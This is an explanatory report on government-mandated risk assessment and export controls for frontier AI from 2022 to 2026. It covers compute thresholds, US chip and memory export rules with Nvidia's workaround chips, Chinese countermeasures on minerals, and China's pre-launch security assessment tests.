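# Government-mandated risk assessment and export controls for frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

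## What the two instruments are and the law behind them

Governments use two main legal instruments to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The first, mandatory risk assessment, requires a developer to work out, usually before release, what harm a new model could cause or help someone to cause. Officials require this to learn whether the model is safe enough to release. The second, export control, restricts which countries, companies and people may obtain the model, the chips that train and run it, or the use of those chips over a network.

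The export controls are mainly American, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and American tools help make them. The assessment duties come from China, the European Union, several American states and South Korea. The two instruments developed under different statutes and officials, but both use the same few technical ideas.

### Models, weights and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train one by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the data well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and whoever holds them can run the model.

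Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models). Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (closed-weight models). The difference matters for both risk assessment and export controls. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed-weight model can restrict the service the same day, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Export officials can't recall them either, and the US Commerce Department exempted published weights from its first control on model weights in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

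Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which measures the amount of computation rather than its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) gives developers a simple approximation in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act:

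training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above 10^25, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and well below 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If the developer doubled both the parameters and the tokens, compute would rise fourfold, to about 1.4 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin makes no difference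 for a model at 3.6 × 10^25, but a model that its developer puts at 1.1 × 10^25 could be on either side of the AI Act's threshold.

Developers may also calculate the number of operations from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its worked examples, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. The two instruments are therefore linked, because a compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model and a chip control limits how quickly a country can perform those operations.

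### Why laws count operations, and what the count misses

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler defend this with research on scaling laws, which found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, and that better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. They also list several administrative advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model. And because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares small firms. On their 2024 assumptions, renting the chips for the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations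 and $70 million at 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that the concentrated supply chain for chips makes it feasible to shut particular buyers out. Export controls also rely on that concentration.

The first weakness of compute as a proxy for risk is that the two are only indirectly related. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, less direct than capability, which is itself imperfect.

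A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would take the largest runs from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in roughly 20 months. It is not obvious whether legislators should then raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips bring smaller and less dangerous developers over it, which is a reason to raise it.

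Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including data it throws away. But it leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. A developer can therefore produce a distilled model with much of its parent's ability and report only a small part of the compute behind it.

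*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main threshold regimes attach no obligation to compute used after training. Newer models use this compute to reach better answers by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is hard to dispute that repeated sampling can reduce the training compute needed.

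Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, with tests of actual capability deciding which safeguards a developer must adopt. That answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger. It does less to solve the problems of distillation and of compute spent after training, because the filter can still miss a dangerous model. Lawmakers have partly addressed this gap. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU can designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, and American bills often add a test of revenue or of spending on compute.

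### Four strengths of assessment duty

A law that covers a model imposes duties on the model's developer. These duties differ most in who else has a say.

At the weakest level, the developer must write a safety framework (a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards), test the model for dangerous abilities, and publish some account of this work. CSIS compared nine texts, among them six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the developer Anthropic, and found that all nine include a framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication. At this level, nobody outside the company has to check the work, but a regulator or a court can hold the company to what it has said in writing.

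A stronger duty is to give the government access, either to the test results or to the model itself. The 2023 executive order required developers above its threshold to share their safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has gone further by testing models before release, but under voluntary agreements with companies. Government testers may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company does not, but access alone gives them no power to stop a release.

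An independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires, is stronger still. CSIS records that New York's RAISE Act began with a duty of outside review but lost it before signature, and that California's S.B. 53 gained one in July 2025 but lost it in the final text. Illinois kept the duty in its S.B. 315. An audit's value depends on the standard it applies, since an auditor can certify very little against a vague framework.

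The strongest duty is approval before release, which bars the developer from launching a model until an authority consents. If an overworked or undecided agency does not act, the model stays unreleased, whereas the three weaker duties would let the release go ahead. OpenAI advocated licensing of powerful models in 2023. In spring 2026 the White House briefly considered requiring models to pass a review before release, but the order it issued that June set up only a voluntary scheme.

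### How American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gave US export rules for civilian technology a permanent legal basis (Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018). A separate statute covers arms exports (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Under the 2018 Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports need no licence, but each exporter has to work through a series of questions to establish whether its export needs one.

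The first question is whether the regulations cover the item at all. They cover goods of US origin, goods shipped from the United States, and foreign goods with more than a minimal share of controlled US content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods made entirely abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made item is covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The United States can therefore forbid a factory in Taiwan to ship a chip to China even if the chip contains no American parts, because it was made with American tools.

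The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a control list with numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips (the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment), and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on measures of its processing performance. An item without a specific entry can usually be exported freely, but Kansas State University notes that some destinations, users and uses remain off limits, and that exporters are responsible for classifying their items correctly.

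The exporter must then consider the destination, the use and the user. Section 744.23 of the EAR, the rule on supercomputers and advanced chips, combines these tests (Bureau of Industry and Security, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, 2025). It requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is going to a prohibited use, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that it is. For the most advanced chips, the requirement also depends on ownership, not just location, so a cloud company headquartered in China needs a licence even if its data centre is in another country.

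The same section sets out how BIS reviews licence applications. BIS starts from a presumption of denial for buyers located or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), and from a presumption of approval for buyers from the United States and listed partner countries. It reviews applications for certain less powerful chips case by case. Much of export policy consists of moving a product or country from one of these standards to another, which BIS can do without changing what needs a licence.

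The Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published in February 1997, names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals to whom sellers may not ship specified items without a licence. Each entry has its own review policy, and the restrictions can cover ordinary goods. On 2 December 2024 alone, BIS announced 140 additions connected with advanced chipmaking, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

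An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export", and showing someone a document or explaining it aloud is enough. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So if a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, her employer has exported them to China. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or certain protected groups, such as refugees, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. AI companies employ researchers from many countries, so a control on technology also limits which employees may do which jobs.

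BIS normally makes these changes by publishing a rule. It issued the first chip controls as an interim final rule with a request for comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). But it can also write to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under section 744.23, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a prohibited use, and the notice must come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. The official may give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. There is no comment period, and the public may learn of the letter only if the recipient discloses it.

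These controls all apply to goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS long advised that a provider who ships nothing to the customer is not exporting. But in November 2026 it began to require licences when foreign data centres give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports every part of the new rule, and points out that Congress did not pass a bill, backed by BIS, to widen the Act.

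### Main steps, October 2022 to December 2026

Sources give different dates for the remote access rule. WilmerHale says it was issued on 15 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says it was released on 16 November and scheduled for publication on 19 November, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) uses 19 November. The October 2023 date for the tightening comes from Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

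| Date | Instrument | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Export control | BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| 15 August 2023 | Assessment | China's generative AI rules take effect, with a security assessment before public launch |
| 17 October 2023 | Export control | BIS extends the controls to less powerful chips and more countries |
| 30 October 2023 | Assessment | President Biden orders developers to report safety tests on models above 10^26 operations |
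| 2 December 2024 | Export control | BIS announces two new foreign direct product rules and 140 Entity List additions |
| 13 January 2025 | Export control | BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and the first control on model weights |
| 20 January 2025 | Assessment | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| April 2025 | Export control | The US government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market |
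| May 2025 | Export control | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| 2 August 2025 | Assessment | The EU's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | Assessment | California's governor signs S.B. 53 |
| December 2025 | Assessment | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| December 2025 | Export control | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
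| January 2026 | Assessment | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect |
| June 2026 | Assessment | A US executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control | A US directive blocks non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable |
| 2 August 2026 | Assessment | The European Commission's power to fine model providers begins |
| November 2026 | Export control | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and rescinds the Diffusion Rule |
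| December 2026 | Export control | BIS continues to take comments on the remote access rule, until 19 January 2027 |

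## The first chip controls, October 2022 to December 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule that, from 21 October, required a licence for every sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, and BIS told exporters to expect a refusal. The rule applied to all buyers in China, from games companies to weapons laboratories, whereas the Entity List had restricted particular Chinese buyers.

### The October 2022 rule and its reasons

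The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the controls in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that Chinese forces were using advanced computing to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It also wrote that Chinese weapons designers were using advanced computing for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that Chinese authorities were using AI to track citizens.

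BIS did not limit the control to military buyers, because it thought this would fail under "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. The policy makes it hard for an exporter to tell what a Chinese customer will do with a product, which weakens any control that depends on the exporter knowing.

BIS's strongest published evidence concerned supercomputers. It cited TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built with American processors and which US officials believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. The 2022 text says much less about AI models and describes AI mainly as a tool for data analysis and surveillance. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the rule was issued. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule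 a year later, made large foundation models central to its argument, on the grounds that they could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction.

The 2022 rule also required licences for parts going into any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second at 64-bit precision), and for a range of chipmaking equipment. BIS restricted any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better.

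Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to foreign-made chips and supercomputer parts, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. They could also apply to chips that Chinese companies designed and had made in Taiwan. BIS tightened the rules further for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved. One commenter warned that some people might give up their US nationality to do this work, and that the Chinese government would pay them to obtain another country's passport. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it "highly discourages" this but has no authority over immigration. BIS exempted deemed exports from the new chip licensing requirement, so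 American chip companies didn't need new licences to share technology with their Chinese staff in the United States.

### How Nvidia met the first test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. In its own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Chips typically run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a chip gets much the same score at either precision.

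Including the transfer rate had a technical justification. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which exchange results throughout training. If the connections are slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for data. A fast chip with slow connections is therefore less useful for training large models, although it may work well for tasks that fit on one chip.

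The A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, just reached both limits, so the controls covered it. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and it transfers exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was far above the processing limit and transfers 900 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia needed to get below only one limit to sell chips to China without a licence, so it reduced their transfer rate. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for China, with the A100's processing performance and a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it introduced the H800, a version of the H100 whose transfer rate was also reduced.

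An A800 takes 1.5 times as long as an A100 to move the same data between chips, and an H800 takes 2.25 times as long as an H100. But the effect on a training run can be much smaller, because chips can calculate while data is moving. If an A100 cluster spends 10% of its time idle, waiting for data, and that waiting time grows by half while everything else stays the same, the run takes only 5% longer. Engineers can also reorganise the work so that more of the data moves while the chips are calculating. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

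The Bureau of Industry and Security came to a similar view in its 2023 rule. It reported that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it removed the transfer test. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 legally for almost a year.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The rule that BIS released on 17 October 2023 kept the old processing score under a new name, total processing performance or TPP, and added a second measure:

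TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. TPP uses the ordinary, "dense" speed, not the "sparse" speed that manufacturers often advertise, which can be twice as high because the chip skips some of the zeros. The area includes only processing silicon made with three-dimensional transistors.

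The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses thresholds to divide data-centre chips into two classes. Entry 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. BIS added performance density to the thresholds to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

| TPP | Performance density | Class |
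|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The density test largely achieves BIS's aim. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would fall into the top class. The designer would have to cut it into ten to get each piece below 1,600, and would then have to reconnect them. Spreading the processing over more silicon is no easier, because a chip with a TPP just below 4,800 avoids the lower class only if it covers about 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of an H100.

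The next table applies both tests to Nvidia's chips, using the company's published speeds, transfer rates and chip areas. The European Commission also uses the 989 trillion figure for the H100 in its worked example. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Class, 2023 rule |
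|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | None |

The A100 exceeds the top TPP limit by only 4%, while the H100 has more than three times the limit. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the lower class, but the chip also had to be large to avoid the licence requirement. At that TPP, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density of 3.2 or more and would need a licence. Nvidia kept the density low by using silicon the size of an H100 with only 15% of the H100's processing performance. Since BIS no longer counted the transfer rate, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

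BIS reviewed applications to export top-class data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. For lower-class chips, it created a licence exception under which the exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it may ship or must apply for a licence. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), which corrected the rule, added that BIS would review licence applications for these less sensitive chips case by case.

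Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded that limit, so it also needed a notification before export to China. Nvidia soon made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the extension by citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Most buyers in the added countries could expect approval if they were not headquartered in China. BIS also asked cloud providers for comments on possible new rules for their services, but it did not restrict remote access.

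Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November, 30 days after its release. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already explained, in response to a request for longer notice, that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, as well as parts for supercomputers.

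### Memory and the December 2024 rule

Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, and Nvidia made use of that in the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read about 4 terabytes per second from it. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20, which needed no licence, was slower than the H100 at calculation but faster at supplying data to the processor.

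Memory bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 57.

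The H20's processor is fast enough to produce about 2,100 tokens a second, since each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total, and the chip can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. But the processor is idle most of the time while data is read from memory. Operators can reduce this idle time by serving many users together, because reading the weights once then produces a token for each user. In large batches, processor speed becomes the limit again, and the H100's processor is nearly seven times as fast. The H20 is therefore poor for training but competitive for some kinds of service, especially when users want long answers quickly.

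The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024. AI chips use HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argued that a faster processor is wasted without faster memory, and that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM.

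The new control applies to memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre it covers. For example, a stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres would have a density of about 7.3. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production was above the limit. As with processors, BIS measured density so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. It set a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for foreign companies operating in China.

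The control covers HBM only when it is sold separately. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the processor's classification. The H20 therefore remained legal to export with its memory, while Chinese chip designers lost their legal source of HBM. This fits BIS's stated purpose of slowing China's production of AI chips. But the control did little to limit China's capacity to run models on imported chips, and the H20 needed no licence until April 2025.

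BIS also changed its definition of an advanced memory factory. The old definition was based on the width of the features on the chip (18 nanometres or less), and a factory could stay above that width while stacking its chips higher. The new one is based on the size of each memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM control. This gave buyers four weeks to place last orders, although BIS had written about delay and stockpiling the year before.

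### Dutch and Japanese equipment

American companies make many, but not all, of the tools in a chip factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it competes with Japan's Nikon in the older deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government had kept the extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands expanded their controls. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, without naming China, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines on 1 September. Chinese factories bought machines before the rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023, though part of this was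 the delivery of older orders.

By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology, so it added two more foreign direct product rules for equipment. One applies to listed Chinese chipmakers. Because American tools are so common in chip factories, BIS presumes that any chip was made partly with them, and an exporter therefore has to assume that a foreign machine containing even one chip is covered. BIS mostly exempted countries able to impose their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. This avoided a dispute with both governments, but it also made much of the policy's success depend on Japanese and Dutch licensing officials.

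### China's controls on minerals

China responded by restricting exports of materials whose production it dominates. On 3 July 2023, after the Netherlands had announced its controls but before they took effect, the Chinese government said that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. China extended the licence requirement to some kinds of graphite, the main material in battery anodes, in December 2023, and to antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024.

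These were licensing systems for all destinations, like Japan's. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American memory rule, China went further and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, along with superhard materials such as certain synthetic diamonds. It also threatened to punish companies in other countries that passed Chinese supplies on to American buyers, which is close to the American practice of applying export rules to products even after they cross borders.

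The minerals gave China less direct influence over AI than American chips gave Washington. AI processors are mainly silicon, and a gallium shortage would affect radar makers well before it affected Nvidia. Other countries can recover both metals as by-products of refining aluminium and zinc, although new plants take years to build and may not survive if China resumes cheap exports. China's export controls were more effective as a warning to American defence companies about how much they relied on a single supplier.

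### The early argument over self-reliance

Supporters of the chip controls expected them to preserve or widen the American lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. In October, Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, explained why the new package might achieve this. It blocked AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the components of those machines, so a Chinese company that found a substitute at one stage would meet another obstacle at the next.

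Critics thought the controls would strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they were meant to hold back. As long as Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to use inferior domestic chips, and domestic chipmakers had few demanding customers. A ban would give those chipmakers a protected market and the income to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. He had a large commercial interest, but others made the same point. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls focused.

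The two sides disagreed most about what China would have done without the controls. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so continued sales might only have paid for the same programme more slowly. But the rule also says China responded to the restrictions by funding research, building new factories and supporting domestic toolmakers. The controls clearly didn't create the ambition, but they seem to have made Chinese companies more willing to buy what the programme produced, which government money alone had not achieved.

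The first hard evidence of the controls' effect came in August 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Critics took it as proof that the controls had failed within a year. Supporters answered that SMIC had relied on imported deep ultraviolet machines, that its costs were probably high, and that the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, had mass-produced chips of that generation in 2018. The phone did not settle the dispute. AI developers need hundreds of thousands of large processors, and it was still unclear how many working chips SMIC could make, and with whose machines and memory.

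The release of DeepSeek's V3 in the last week of 2024 revived the dispute, because the model came close to the best American models at a much lower reported training cost. But it was weak evidence of Chinese self-reliance in chips, since DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips that the 2022 limit on data transfer speed had allowed Nvidia to keep selling to China.

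## China's security assessment before public launch, from August 2023

A Chinese company needs its government's consent before it can offer the public a chatbot like DeepSeek's. This system, in force since 15 August 2023, is stricter than President Biden's order of October 2023 because officials can keep a service off the market. But most of the required tests concern prohibited content rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

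### The duty and who owes it

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The Measures don't define the quoted phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone clearly fits it. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call assessment and filing the core regulatory requirement for these products.

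A model needs an assessment if the public can use it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Even the largest model in the country needs no assessment if its developer uses it only in-house. Companies that sell access through a programming interface count as providers. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

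Penalties come mainly from older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. App stores also enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. According to 解 and 赵, the store told the developers that they lacked the licences China required, and pointed them to earlier rules on synthetic media.

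Article 17 sets no deadline for the assessment. It refers to older rules on algorithm filing, which give a company ten working days after a service starts to file. Companies have to wait before launching because of a separate procedure for large models, which officials call "launch filing".

### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes launch filing step by step. The company first notifies the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form. It then assesses its own service and prepares the assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, blocked-keyword list and test questions. It also sets up test accounts, some with its additional moderation switched on and some without.

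Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If they are not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Once satisfied, the officials forward the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. The CAC gives each successful applicant a filing number, which it publishes. Unsuccessful applicants have to start the launch filing again. The guide sets no deadline for officials at either level.

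Accounts without moderation let officials see how the model answers without a filter, and therefore how much the service depends on the filter. A filter can block a bad answer before a user sees it, but it doesn't make the model less likely to produce one.

Companies that build a service on another company's filed model register the service but don't need to submit an assessment report. The 2024 technical standard required anyone building on a third party's foundation model to choose a filed one, which in effect excludes foreign models not filed in China.

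### The tests in the standard

The Measures do not specify what a security assessment should contain. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided the details on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, known as TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and other AI companies helped draft the document.

It lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the country's image, or promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A piece of training data or a model's answer passes only if it contains none of the 31.

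Developers must check each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They check again after collection. The assessment then adds these tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
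| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers, in separate checks by people, keywords and a classifier | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The third test uses the model's unfiltered answers. The company takes its questions from a bank that should contain at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It should update the bank every month.

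Questions for the two refusal tests come from separate banks of at least 500 each. The questions a model must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this test, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything connected with politics.

A company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does the work itself, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance. A company that fails a test can continue its application by showing that another measure is equally effective or by explaining how it will meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the requirements are "partially met", and officials decide whether that is enough.

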